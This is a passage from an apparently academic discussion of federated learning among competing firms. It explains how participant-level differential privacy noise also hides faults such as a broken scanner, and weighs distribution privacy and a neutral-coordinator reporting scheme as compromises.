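Noise that prevents a competitor from detecting a collaborator's new product also prevents partners from detecting faults such as a broken scanner. Participant-level privacy quantifies this conflict, because its limit applies to every detector regardless of who runs it or why. A hospital that wants to catch 90% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 5% needs $\varepsilon$ to be at least 2.9, ignoring $\delta$. At that level, the guarantee no longer rules out a competitor having an equally good detector.

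Distribution privacy could in principle hide some changes in a partner's data while leaving others detectable. The partners could agree that defect rates are secret and sensor calibration isn't, and add noise only in the directions that reveal defect rates. This would work only if the two kinds of change affect the model in clearly different ways. A badly calibrated sensor can also raise the recorded defect rate, and the noise would then make the calibration fault harder to detect.

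A more practical compromise might be for each firm to check its own data for changes, using the two shift scores that Bhope and colleagues have their clients compute, and report any changes to a neutral coordinator. The contract could set how large a change must be before a firm has to report it, and forbid the coordinator from sharing these reports. This gives the partners some protection against bad data without having to watch each other's updates, but it doesn't stop a competitor from watching them anyway. The coordinator's response may also reveal that a firm reported a change. If the coordinator excludes one firm for a few rounds or moves it to a separate model, the other firms are likely to notice and wonder why.
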